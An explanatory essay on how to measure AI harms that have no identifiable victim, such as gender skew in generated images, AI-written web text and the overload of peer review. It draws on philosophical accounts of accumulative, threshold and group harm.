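# Measuring AI harms that fall on groups and society rather than on identifiable individuals

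## What it means for a harm to have no identifiable victim

Most of the law on harm, and most records of it, start with a person who has lost something, such as a patient who got the wrong drug or a driver whose brakes failed. But for some of the harms that people attribute to artificial intelligence (AI), nobody can identify a particular person whom an AI system injured. This can happen when a stereotype grows stronger, reliable information becomes harder to find, or an institution that many people depend on works less well. Researchers who try to measure such harms draw on philosophy to explain what a harm is and who can suffer one, and on the social sciences for ways to measure what nobody can observe directly.

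### Three cases

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, asked four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source program that generates pictures from written descriptions, for pictures of people in 20 occupations, without mentioning gender. They made 100 images per occupation and version and had a face-analysis program label the apparent gender in each. Engineers came out as men 96 to 97 percent of the time. Men are about 84 percent of engineers in the US workforce, so the pictures exaggerate an existing imbalance. Women are 48 percent of scientists but appeared in only 1 to 18 percent of the images of scientists. The newest and oldest versions are about equally far from an even split of men and women (29.1 and 28.9 points off on average), but the newest is closer to the actual workforce, underrepresenting women by 20.4 points compared with 27.1 for the oldest. Midjourney,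 a commercial generator, also favored men. In a test reported in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated scenes, it drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of publicly accessible web pages contained text that AI had written or revised, up from near zero before 2022. The worry, usually called epistemic pollution, is that much of this text is unreliable and that a web full of it makes it harder for people to form true beliefs or know whom to trust. There is little evidence on whether the text is unreliable.

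The last case is peer review, in which researchers vet one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who form a task force on AI at the management journal Organization Science, studied the journal's submissions in *More Versus Better*. Submissions have risen 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and heavily AI-written manuscripts account for nearly all of the rise. The editors reject almost all of these manuscripts, but someone has to read them first. "But the humans are getting tired," the task force writes. Submissions to AAAI, a large AI conference, rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

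The preprint server arXiv, where volunteer moderators give papers a lighter check instead of peer review, has a related problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice the number two years before, and announced a limit on submissions per author. The previous doubling took eight years. With the limit in force, the server still received 42,000 papers in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The AAAI and arXiv totals do not by themselves show how much of the growth comes from AI. The Organization Science study gives better evidence on this because the journal's editors scored each submission for AI writing.

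### Whose interest, and whose harm

Legal philosophers usually start with Joel Feinberg's account of harm. *Harm and Self-Interest* adopts the view that one person harms another by invading one of the other's interests, and that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Later writers mostly describe harm as "a setback to an interest".

Under this definition, disappointment, distress or annoyance alone is not a harm. Football fans who have placed no bet may badly want their team to win, but in Feinberg's view few of them have a stake in the result, so a defeat disappoints them without harming them. A stranger who feels wretched after seeing a hit-and-run accident has not been harmed either. By the same reasoning, a picture generator does not harm someone merely because its output annoys her. It could harm a school-leaver whose prospects depend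 on what teachers and employers expect an engineer to look like, because she has something to lose. The word "setback" also implies a comparison, either with how things stood before or with how they would have stood otherwise, and that comparison causes much of the difficulty in measuring these harms.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, keeps Feinberg's definition, which concerns persons, but adds that the setback to an interest must be wrongful and distinguishes harms by whose interest is set back. Her main example is a facial-recognition system biased against people of colour. When the system leads to discrimination against a particular person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of this harm over all the people of colour whom the system scans, who may be strangers to each other. But everyone, including people whom the system never scans, has an interest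 in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. A setback to that interest is societal harm, which Smuha holds goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals.

Societal harm is hard to distinguish from collective harm. If every resident has an interest in living in an equal society, then societal harm looks like another sum of harms to individuals, only over a larger group. Jun-E Tan, writing on a London School of Economics blog, says the difference needs clarifying and proposes looking for societal harm in the ties between people. Political polarisation, for instance, can sour relations between two people whom no algorithm has harmed directly. This approach works well for trust and social cohesion, but less well for the rule of law, which is hard to describe as a tie between particular people. Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can suffer harm as such. In practice,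 a complete count of harmed members captures all of a collective harm but might miss part of a societal one.

"Collective harm" has no settled meaning, as Smuha notes. The philosopher Julia Nefsky uses it for harm that many acts produce together, although each does little or nothing alone. Below, "accumulative harm" means harm of this kind, and "collective harm" has Smuha's meaning.

### Facts about groups and facts about members

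Part of the difficulty is logical. Suppose every singer in a choir is over sixty. This is true of the choir only because it is true of each singer, and philosophers call such a property distributive. The same choir may be well balanced between high and low voices, but no single singer is balanced in that sense. Balance is non-distributive because it belongs to the group as a whole, not to each member.

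A group's risk is easy to confuse with the risk of an individual member. Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, imagines that an analysis of a large dataset finds a relatively high rate of some incurable disease among people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. Mary owns both. As a member of the group she is at high risk, yet she may be the healthiest person on earth. If the property is non-distributive and she sells the car, she leaves the group and its risk figure no longer applies to her. Both descriptions of Mary can be true, and which one matters depends on how someone wants to use it.

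The skew in the pictures of engineers is also non-distributive. A single picture of a male engineer is unobjectionable, since most engineers are men, and the fault appears only across the hundred pictures, not in the one that a given user received. But this does not by itself show that the harm is non-distributive, meaning that it can truly be ascribed to a group or society but to no member taken singly. Any rate is a fact about a group, and it may still reflect ordinary injuries to individuals whom nobody has found.

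### What "no identifiable victim" can mean

The phrase "no identifiable victim" covers situations that call for different evidence. Sometimes real people are harmed, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 out of every 100,000 girls would have gone on to study engineering, but after years of exposure to AI-generated pictures only 950 do. If the pictures caused the drop, at least 50 girls who would have studied engineering did not. No inquiry will reveal which ones, because each of the 99,050 girls who chose something else can give other reasons for her choice. They are statistical victims, people whose harm shows only in a changed rate.

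Asking people whether AI has harmed them will not find statistical victims, because the victims do not know they were harmed. This is closely related to what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem, in which AI systems are so opaque that people often fail to notice a harm, let alone prove its cause. Evidence of the harm has to come from comparing rates between people who saw the pictures and similar people who did not, ideally with the pictures assigned at random. Even a good comparison gives only a net figure. If the pictures put off seventy girls and spurred on twenty others, the comparison shows the same drop as if they had put off fifty and spurred on none.

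In other cases it is easy to say who bears the loss, but each person loses almost nothing. If padded, machine-written pages delay each of 100 million people by ten seconds, the total is nearly 280,000 hours. This is Smuha's threshold problem, in which the harm to each person is too small to be worth challenging. Evidence of such a harm has to be a total, the small effect on each person multiplied by the number of people, and the multiplication also enlarges any error. If the true delay might be anything from zero to twenty seconds, the total might be anything from nothing to about 556,000 hours. Philosophers dispute whether trivial losses or contributions add up to a serious wrong, but they need a defensible total to apply that debate to a particular case.

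Another kind of harm damages something that no individual owns, such as the standing of a group or a good that people hold in common. When peer review fails, "peer-reviewed" stops being a reason to believe a paper, and a complete list of reviewers' lost evenings and authors' delays would omit that harm. Even people who never open a journal rely on peer review, for example through their doctors. Similarly, pictures that leave women out of engineering may do representational harm, which is harm through the way a system depicts a social group, whether or not any girl changes her plans. Evidence of these harms has to concern the group or the good itself, such as how systems depict the group, what people come to believe about it, or whether reviewers can still tell strong papers from weak ones.

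A single case can involve all of these harms. If a tired reviewer skims and rejects a good paper, its author is a statistical victim of the surge in submissions. Many other reviewers lose an hour each, and decisions across the whole review system may become worth less. A survey of reviewers' workload would measure the lost hours, but not the harm to the author or the decline in the value of decisions. Gartenberg and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring that decline. They found that heavily AI-generated reviews are worse written than human ones and focus more on theory and less on data, though a narrower review can still lead to the right decision.

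### Constructs, indicators and baselines

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the web has become a less reliable source of information. Reliability here is what social scientists call a construct, something that nobody can observe directly. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the indicator really measures it. Because a setback is a comparison, the researcher also needs a baseline, the level that the indicator had, or would have had, without the AI system.

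The share of pages that contain AI text is the easiest indicator to obtain, but estimates of it differ widely. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of a random sample of English-language pages from July 2026. A month later, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 24 percent, although both teams sampled the same web archive and used the same detection program, Open Pangram (the second team added another detector for English pages). The gap probably comes from how the teams handled the data. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and correct for the detectors' errors, including AI text that they miss, while Bestvater and colleagues report the share that the program flags. The first study's restriction to English cannot explain its lower estimate, since AI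 text is more common in English than in other languages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues' figure rises from 10 percent to more than a third.

The baseline for this indicator is fairly good. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports in its methodology that Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of those were probably false alarms. Validity is the bigger problem, because even a perfect detector would only establish whether a person or AI wrote each page. It would count a careful article that its author polished with AI the same as an invented product review.

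Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tried a more direct indicator. They estimate that AI wrote or helped write about 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025. They extracted factual claims from archived pages, had people check them against outside sources, and tested whether months with more AI text also had a larger share of refuted claims. They found no significant correlation (−0.19), although a majority of the US adults they surveyed believed that falsehoods were becoming more common.

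So there is good evidence for the volume of AI text but not for a decline in accuracy. The lack of evidence for a decline is less reassuring than it sounds, because the sample was small. Fifty checkers took five articles each, an average of fewer than eight for each of the 33 monthly samples. Only the first four months precede ChatGPT, so if the articles were evenly spread, the baseline rests on about thirty of them.

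The indicator also misses some harms. The program that extracted the claims was told to skip opinions and vague statements, and the checkers did not count a claim as an error if they found no evidence either way. A web full of confident, empty, uncheckable prose would therefore score well. The error rate would not capture a loss of trust either. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the nearer danger may be that readers who can no longer tell human from machine text will discount everything they find online, including accurate pages.

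## Harms made up of many negligible contributions

Some of the harms that people attribute to AI would have to come from many small contributions, such as single pictures or web pages, none of which does much alone. As examples from outside AI, Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, mentions plastic bags, car journeys and bottled water, where one person's act may be harmless but millions of people doing the same thing causes harm.

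### The harmless torturers

The standard example comes from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* gives a simple version. A dial controls the electric current running through a victim. A thousand people each turn the dial up one notch, and the victim can't feel the difference a single notch makes. By the last notch he is in excruciating pain. Yet each torturer can say he did nothing wrong, because the victim would have suffered just as much without his turn of the dial.

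Parfit also has a benevolent version, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to send to ten thousand men dying of thirst in the desert. Whatever they give is shared out among the men from a cart. One pint comes to about a drop per man, which nobody would notice, but all the pints together would end the men's suffering.

These cases are awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They are also awkward for anyone measuring harm, because identifying a setback requires the same comparison. Removing one picture or one web page makes no measurable difference.

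One of the two solutions Parfit tried is to accept that a harm can be real even if nobody notices it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with this conclusion but finds his arguments for it questionable, partly because they treat pain as the model for all harm. This objection matters for AI because people can lose an opportunity or hold a false belief without ever noticing, whereas the idea of an unfelt increase in pain is strange. If harm is a setback to an interest, as Feinberg held, a person can be harmed without feeling anything.

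Parfit's other solution is to condemn an act because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky objects that this does not explain what makes an act part of the set, so a torturer whose turn of the dial made no difference can deny that he was among those who did the harm.

### Expected harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that the torturers' excuse is false, because some contributions do make a difference and nobody knows in advance which ones. His main example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about that many. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who does not know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore the suffering of one chicken.

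The size of the crate does not affect the expected harm of a single act. If every thousandth act triggers 1,000 units of harm, each act has an expected harm of 1/1,000 × 1,000, which is one unit. More generally, if n acts together do B units of harm and g units of good, the expected value of a single act is (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

Kagan points out that whether an act made a difference depends on how many people act in total, so the thousandth act is no more responsible for the damage than the 999 before it. If exactly 5,000 people act, any one of them could have prevented the fifth trigger by not acting, so each made a difference of 1,000 units. If 5,400 people act, the fifth trigger goes off with or without any given person, so nobody made a difference. The total harm is 5,000 units in both cases, but adding up the individual differences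 gives 5 million units for the 5,000 people and zero for the 5,400. Counting the expected harm of one unit per act gives totals of 5,000 and 5,400, which are about right.

All this assumes that people have no special information about where the threshold lies. Kagan concedes that a shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today could buy the 67th with no expected harm to any chicken. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the appeal to expected consequences fails. One of his points is that supply chains contain buffers, which Nefsky also discusses, according to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). A shopper who knows about the buffers may be confident of being far from any threshold, in which case their purchase has a well-below-average chance of making a difference. This is a serious problem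 for a shopper deciding what to buy, but a smaller one for someone estimating a total, because if some purchases have a below-average chance of triggering an order, others must have an above-average chance.

### Whether there has to be a threshold

Nobody keeps count in the torture machine case, as the butcher does in his, but Kagan argues that some turn of the dial must still make a felt difference. He imagines asking the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. With no current, the victim says no. If every setting felt exactly the same as the one before, he would have to keep saying no, even after a thousand steps, when he is in agony, so his answer must change at some setting.

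The change from one setting to the next may be very slight. Kagan suggests the victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Or two neighboring settings might feel identical when he compares them directly but different when he compares each with no current. Detecting such differences takes a lot of data. Telling 10 percent from 11 percent, for example, takes nearly 15,000 reports at each setting by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect).

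Nefsky replied to Kagan, also in 2011, that there may be no precise threshold to cross. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), another blog post, quotes the reply at length. Suppose that every angler in a village takes one fish too many and the stock can no longer replenish itself. On Kagan's view, one particular fish made the difference. But there may be no sharp line between a stock that can replenish itself and one that cannot, just as no single grain of wheat turns a few grains into a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) connects the ancient puzzle of the heap with words that have blurred boundaries, such as "bald" and "tall".

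Nefsky also imagines a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time, and eventually the reading jumps from 0 to 1. The voltage was already within the meter's margin of error, so some disturbance in the machine or the room, rather than the last increase, probably caused the jump.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* grants that the last increase may be harmless. But given the actual disturbance, there was some minimum voltage at which the meter would have jumped, so one of the earlier increases made the difference. In the fish example, only the word "healthy" is vague; the number of offspring is exact, and each fish taken, or every few, makes the stock's prospects a little worse.

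A commenter on the post gives a better example for Nefsky's side. If two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, giving one of them an extra drop does not matter at all. Only rough equality matters, and it has no exact boundary. The example is more troubling for social harms than for pain, because fair treatment and equal standing look a lot like rough equality.

Philosophers still disagree about who is right. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, takes a position between Kagan's and Nefsky's. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply that every such case contains a threshold. (On one of them, the epistemic view, every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know.) But the victim may be unable to perceive the threshold, and if only felt differences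 matter, crossing it may do no harm. Gunnemyr also finds problems with two variants of Kagan's argument. One assumes that if a victim cannot tell setting A from B, or B from C, he cannot tell A from C, which is doubtful. The other relies on comparison with a suitable further setting, which may not always exist.

So Nefsky's reply seems to succeed against Kagan's strongest claim, that logic alone rules out a series of steps none of which matters, but it does not show that such a series exists. Much of this dispute does not matter for measurement. If H(k) is the amount of harm after k acts, then the total harm, H(1,000) − H(0), is the sum of the thousand changes from one act to the next. If the total is 1,000 units, the changes average one unit and cannot all be zero. This argument fails only if harm lacks an exact value at some step, which may be true of pain or fairness. But an indicator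 such as the number of girls who choose engineering or the number of errors that reviewers miss has an exact value at every step. Acts therefore have an average effect on the indicator, though it may be far too small to detect in any one act.

### From car exhaust to culture

Feinberg called such cases accumulative harms. In *Rights against Polluters*, Kernohan reports that Feinberg defined them as harms to a person that many people's actions bring about, when no single person's action is enough to cause them. For example, one car doesn't emit enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the exhaust from many cars can build up to an unhealthy level.

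This definition is compatible with both Kagan's and Nefsky's views. No single act is enough to cause the harm, but that could be because each car adds a little harm, because a few cars push the pollution past a harmful threshold, or because no car makes a difference that matters. The victim is still an individual whose lungs are harmed, even if nobody can tell whose exhaust was responsible.

Kernohan argues that rights are the wrong tool against pollution that comes from many sources and affects the public at large. It is easy to say that a single polluter violates a neighbor's rights, but the main philosophical theories of rights cannot justify protecting the public from pollution with many sources. On this view, regulators should aim instead to prevent harm to people's interests.

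In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression*, Kernohan (1998) extends the idea from air pollution to culture. In a passage quoted by Levin (2010) in *The Cost of Free Speech*, Kernohan starts from people's interest in finding out what is worth pursuing in life. People get many of their beliefs from their culture, and in an unequal culture many of those beliefs rest on the assumption that some people matter less than others. Basing one's aims in life on such a belief sets back that interest, and the person harmed may never notice. Kernohan holds that a polluted culture also damages self-respect, and that a liberal state should therefore take a strong role in reforming it.

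Levin applies Kernohan's notion of cultural pollution to pornography and hate speech and expects three effects. Members of the dominant culture come to believe that women and minorities are worth less, women and minorities come to believe it themselves, and they then either argue back less often or find that nobody listens. The notion is hard to test as a whole, but researchers could test each effect separately, using surveys of what people believe and records of who speaks and who gets an answer.

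The comparison with exhaust is useful but loose. Twice as many cars emit about twice as much soot, and a roadside meter can measure the concentration. The harm from stereotyped pictures does not scale so neatly with their number. The thousandth picture of a male engineer may do less than the tenth, and some viewers may react against it. Culture also had other sources of stereotypes before AI, so any contribution from AI adds to a level that was already high.

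### Thresholds, insignificant differences and compounds

*Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) treats the torturers, the polluters and the oppressive culture as cases of aggregative harm, which is a bad outcome of many separate acts that nobody intentionally coordinated. The harm is essentially aggregative if the outcome is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm done by each act. The category excludes harm done by a company or a gang with a common plan, because the group as a whole can be held responsible for what it did. The sum counts only wrongful harm, and a person can add to a harm without doing anything wrong, so even a complete list of everybody's wrongdoing may leave out most of the harm.

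Kahn distinguishes three types of case. In a threshold case, many acts raise some quantity, and harm follows when it passes a certain level. Climate change is the most prominent example, with several tipping points at unknown levels. Harm can also occur when the quantity is either too low or too high, as when a seminar discussion suffers because the group is too small or too large.

In an insignificant difference case, a small change in the underlying quantity makes no moral difference at any level, but a large change does. Kahn classifies the harmless torturers as such a case, but notes that Kagan denies such cases exist. Most philosophers call these differences "imperceptible". Kahn avoids the word because the category depends on whether a difference matters morally, which is separate from whether anyone can perceive it.

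One of Kahn's real-life examples is microaggressions, small slights such as a thoughtless question or joke about somebody's background. No set number of them produces an injustice, but in large quantities they wear away the social conditions that allow members of a stigmatized group to respect themselves. Kahn notes that some are rude or insulting even in isolation, and it is easy to say why people should avoid those. Others are harmless or nearly so until they become constant in someone's life. A picture of a male engineer would belong to this second kind.

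Gentrification is another of the examples. No single affluent newcomer prices long-term residents out of a neighborhood, and none does wrong by moving somewhere affordable. Together they raise rents and replace the shops and venues that residents used with ones they cannot afford. Gentrification seems to fit the type less well than microaggressions do, though. A family leaves in a particular month because its rent has risen by a particular amount, so one more newcomer could be enough to force it out, as Kagan describes. The slow loss of familiar places fits the type better than this displacement does.

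In a compound case, the harm requires several kinds of contribution. Kahn borrows an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who asked why working-class single mothers in American cities are so vulnerable to homelessness. The causes include government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, the choices of businesses and consumers, and common attitudes. Kahn sees no reason to treat any one of these as the cause and the rest as background.

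Kahn also imagines three chemicals that are harmless separately but react in a lake to form a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release chemical A, thirty release B and forty release C, and any amount of each is enough for the reaction. Under Parfit's principle, only the twenty who released A would be at fault, since they are the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths. Kahn thinks this is unfair, because the other seventy did much the same thing, and unreliable, because the gas still forms if even one person releases A anyway. Under Nefsky's approach, which Kahn prefers, all ninety would have to hold back.

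### What to measure

Each of Kahn's types needs a different kind of measurement. The obvious method, scoring every act or output for harm and adding up the scores, can fail for any of them.

When harm depends on thresholds, the obvious method of working out what would have happened without each act fails because of overdetermination. In the example of 5,400 acts, an auditor using this method gets zero for every act, although together the acts did 5,000 units of harm. Removing one act from the full set tests only the last step, which usually falls between two thresholds, where a single act doesn't change the total harm. A legal rule that assesses one incident at a time can go wrong in the same way. The researcher needs to find the tipping point.

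Peer review may be a case of this kind. Editors at Organization Science have so far rejected nearly all the heavily AI-written manuscripts, so the quality of published papers might hold steady for years and then fall when reviewers begin to skim or refuse. Until then, quality would look the same as if the extra manuscripts were harmless. Tracking reviewers' load, such as the number of manuscripts per willing reviewer, would help. So would comparing journals under light and heavy loads, because some may already have passed a limit that others are approaching.

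When each contribution to a harm is very small, scoring contributions one at a time leaves them out of the total, because each score rounds to zero. If an auditor rates pictures for harm in whole points and the true effect of each is a hundredth of a point, every picture gets a zero. A million pictures then also total zero, when the true figure is 10,000 points. Finer scoring would not help much, because nobody could detect the effect of one picture.

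Suppose (again with invented numbers) that seeing 1,000 pictures of male engineers lowers the share of girls who would consider engineering from 15 percent to 10 percent, with each picture contributing equally. An experiment that shows one group all 1,000 pictures and another group none needs about 700 girls in each group to detect the effect reliably. An experiment with a single picture needs about 800 million in each. So researchers have to measure the total volume that people see and compare people whose exposure differs a lot. They also need to know how a given volume affects people, which the share of web pages that contain AI text, for instance, doesn't measure.

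Compound harms yield zeros because each cause is harmless alone. Pour any one of Kahn's chemicals into a clean lake and nobody dies. Working backwards from the full set of releases is no better. Removing a single release saves nobody, while removing all of one chemical saves six people, and since that is true of each of the three chemicals, adding up the results gives eighteen deaths instead of six. (How to divide the responsibility when the contributors are AI systems is a further problem.)

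Some harms appear only when several causes occur together, so researchers need to test causes in combination. For example, reviewers at a conference might normally misjudge 10 percent of papers. They might still misjudge 10 percent if AI doubles the number of submissions, or if a third of the reviewers quit, but 25 percent if both happen. Separate studies of submissions and reviewer numbers would each show no effect. Testing every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because ten possible causes, each either present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. Researchers therefore have to use the likely mechanism to choose the few worth testing.

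## Harm to a group as such and to goods held in common

Some philosophers and legal scholars think that certain harms are more than the sum of their effects on individuals, because they fall on a group as a whole or on something that people can only have together. These scholars disagree about why such harms are more than a sum, but most of them agree with their critics that groups matter only because people do.

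### Profiles that fit a group but not its members

Vedder's argument starts from the fact that machine learning sorts people in large datasets into groups by patterns that nobody knew about beforehand. Lenders, insurers or employers may then treat people according to their group's record. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lender's software picks out 1,000 people who shop online after midnight and have recently changed phone company. Of these, 12 percent will default on their loans, compared with 4 percent of all borrowers. Two hundred of them have unstable jobs, and 60 percent of these will default. The other 800 have secure jobs and will all repay. The profile is accurate for the group as a whole, since 120 of the 1,000 default. But nobody in the group has a 12 percent risk, and 800 of them are less likely to default than the average borrower.

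An auditor who compared the software's prediction with the group's record would find nothing wrong. Yet if the lender rejects the whole group, 800 people lose loans they would have repaid. In *KDD*, an article on finding patterns in databases, Vedder (1999) used the term "deindividualization of the person" for this tendency to judge people by a group's characteristics instead of their own.

Existing law covers such cases poorly. Discrimination law lists grounds such as race, sex and religion, but not shopping after midnight. Data protection law covers personal data, and a group profile may contain none until somebody applies it to an identifiable person. Members of the group can seldom complain, because often only the people who made or obtained the profile know that the group exists. Vedder also describes a harm that can occur without anyone making a decision. Mary, who owns a red Opel and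 a terrier, reads in a journal that people like her tend to get a certain disease, and she is frightened. Many countries give patients a right not to know the incidental results of medical tests, and Vedder asks whether people need similar protection from group profiles.

All the losses in these examples fall on individuals, namely Mary and the 800 people without loans. So Vedder's argument shows that people can suffer harm through a group they do not know they belong to, but not that a group can suffer harm when its members do not.

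### Harm that comes with membership

Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, tries to explain how harm to a group can also harm its members even if none of them is worse off overall. He is responding to the non-identity argument, which holds that without slavery, different couples would have met and the living descendants of slaves would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, slavery did not make them worse off, so by the usual comparison it did not harm them. Herstein finds this conclusion wrong and offensive.

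He begins by noting that "Native Americans are worse off because of past crimes" is ambiguous. On the *de dicto* reading, it means that the members of the group, whoever they happen to be, are worse off than its members would otherwise have been. On the *de re* reading, it means that the particular people who now belong to the group are worse off than they themselves would have been. The *de dicto* claim can be true when the *de re* claim is false. Similarly, a school's pupils can do worse on average because it has started to admit weaker pupils, even though no individual pupil's marks have fallen.

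Herstein argues that groups have interests, so if harm is a setback to an interest, a group can suffer harm. He holds that only individuals matter in the end, so harm to a group has no moral weight by itself. But some attachments, such as those to a people or a culture, help to make a person who she is, and when that group fares badly, this is in itself bad for her. Herstein calls this constitutive harm. As an indication of it, he points to the shame that many Germans born after 1945 feel about the Holocaust, and the sorrow of many Jews of the same age. He argues that benefits of other kinds do not cancel constitutive harm, so a person can owe her existence to a historic crime and still be harmed by it in this way.

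The claim about benefits is the most doubtful step. An attachment can be central to someone's identity and still be open to trade-offs. An emigrant may give up the daily use of her language for a safer life and think the exchange worthwhile. Herstein replies to this kind of objection that weighing everything together leads to absurd conclusions, such as that the Holocaust benefited Jews born after it whose lives are good. That is a strong reason to think that harm is not only a matter of the net effect on a person, but a weaker reason to think that identity makes the difference, since the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom he cites, holds more generally that benefits do not cancel harms.

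The point about net effects does not depend on the non-identity argument. Suppose AI tools raise the income of people who speak a minority language, but work so poorly in that language that offices stop using the language. A study of overall welfare would record a net gain. On Herstein's view, the speakers have both gained and been harmed, and subtracting the harm from the gain hides it.

However, harm to a group is not always bad for the people whose identities the group has shaped. Herstein notes that apartheid society formed the identities of both black and white South Africans, but a blow to that society could be good for a black South African and bad for a white one. A researcher who finds that a group or community has suffered a setback still has to find out how it affects different members.

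### The assurance of equal standing

*Dignity and Defamation* (Waldron, 2010), a series of lectures on hate speech, describes damage to what Waldron calls assurance, a confidence that all members of a society supply to one another. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a society in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else does. No real society agrees about justice in detail, but people can be confident that others accept the basics, such as that everybody is equally human and deserves protection from violence and exclusion. With this assurance, nobody has to put up a sign saying that Muslims are welcome. People can leave home without expecting humiliation or attack, and can think about other things.

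Assurance is fragile because it is mostly unspoken. If posters appear that call a minority criminals or vermin, a family from that minority has to think twice before going for a walk, even if the police keep them safe. The posters also show other bigots that they are not alone. Attacks on assurance differ from accumulative harms because a few incidents can do disproportionate damage. Waldron quotes a historian of the Ku Klux Klan who found people still talking in subdued voices about a single cross burned nearby years earlier.

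Waldron does not want to protect people from criticism or contempt in general. He relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which varies with what a person has done, and recognition respect, which people owe to everyone, including criminals. Calling a politician corrupt withholds only appraisal respect, while calling an ethnic group subhuman denies its members recognition respect. According to a review of his later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Waldron understands dignity as a person's status as a member of society in good standing, so he does not propose to measure hurt feelings.

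Waldron compares assurance to street lighting, a public good that ultimately benefits the individuals who walk under the lamps. A utility company can provide lighting, but assurance depends on what millions of people do and refrain from doing. Because each person benefits from assurance, losing it harms individuals, even if nobody can say how much each has lost.

The lectures offer examples and legal opinions rather than measurements. In one opinion, from the Canadian case *R. v. Keegstra*, the chief justice wrote that hate propaganda may lead members of its target group to avoid outsiders or try to blend in with the majority. Researchers could test both predictions. Waldron is concerned with lasting, public displays, so his argument does not extend to everything that an AI system produces. A demeaning picture that a program shows to one user at home is not such a display, but the same picture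 is much closer to one when it appears in a public feed, where members of the group see it and know that others have seen it.

### Goods that people can only enjoy together

Clean air is a public good in the economist's sense, because nobody can keep others from breathing it and one person's breathing leaves no less for anyone else. But a person could enjoy clean air even if nobody else existed. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume contrasts such goods with participatory goods, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives friendship, a team game and a convivial party as examples. A common language and a shared culture are at least partly of this kind. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, defines a participatory good as one that consists of a joint activity. For example, the time friends spend together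 is part of their friendship, not just a means of producing it.

Charles Taylor, another philosopher, calls such goods irreducibly social. He rejects the view that every good must ultimately belong to some individual, which would make a culture only a means to the satisfactions people get from it. In passages quoted in Rothfork's *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, Taylor argues that these satisfactions can't be separated from the culture. The satisfactions of music, for instance, depend on a background understanding that a culture has developed, and the idea of getting them any other way is a fantasy. If those experiences are worth having, then the cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

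Suppose the members of an online forum used to answer one another's programming questions and now ask a chatbot instead. Each of them gets a better answer sooner, and they report in a survey that they are more satisfied, but the forum closes. They have lost the practice of helping one another, and comparing the answers would not measure that loss.

It is less clear that this loss harms anything other than the members. They may miss the company, or learn less now that nobody asks them anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a necessarily collective good can matter morally because of the interests of the individuals who share it. Réaume argues that only a group can have a right to a participatory good, since no individual can enjoy it alone. Morauta disagrees, arguing that an individual's right can rest partly on other people's interests, so she can have the right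 even if her own interest is weak. He concedes that someone's interest in speaking her native language is probably too weak to oblige others to speak it with her.

### The individualist objection

All these accounts face the objection that only individuals live, suffer and flourish, so harm to a group matters only as harm to its members. Philosophers call the underlying principle normative individualism. Michael Hartney, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it as the view that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value". Some supporters argue that a group feels nothing, and that its boundaries shift and overlap with those of other groups, so choosing one group to protect may be arbitrary. Others fear that if a group's interests count in their own right, conservative leaders can invoke them against dissenters, or against the women in the group.

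Few people who defend the concept of group harm reject outright the principle that only individual well-being ultimately matters. Miodrag Jovanović does, holding that groups such as nations and religious communities can have value apart from what they contribute to their members' well-being. Herstein accepts the principle, and so does Dwight Newman, although he argues that a group has interests beyond the combined interests of its members. The practical dispute is therefore whether someone who cares only about individuals still needs to study groups.

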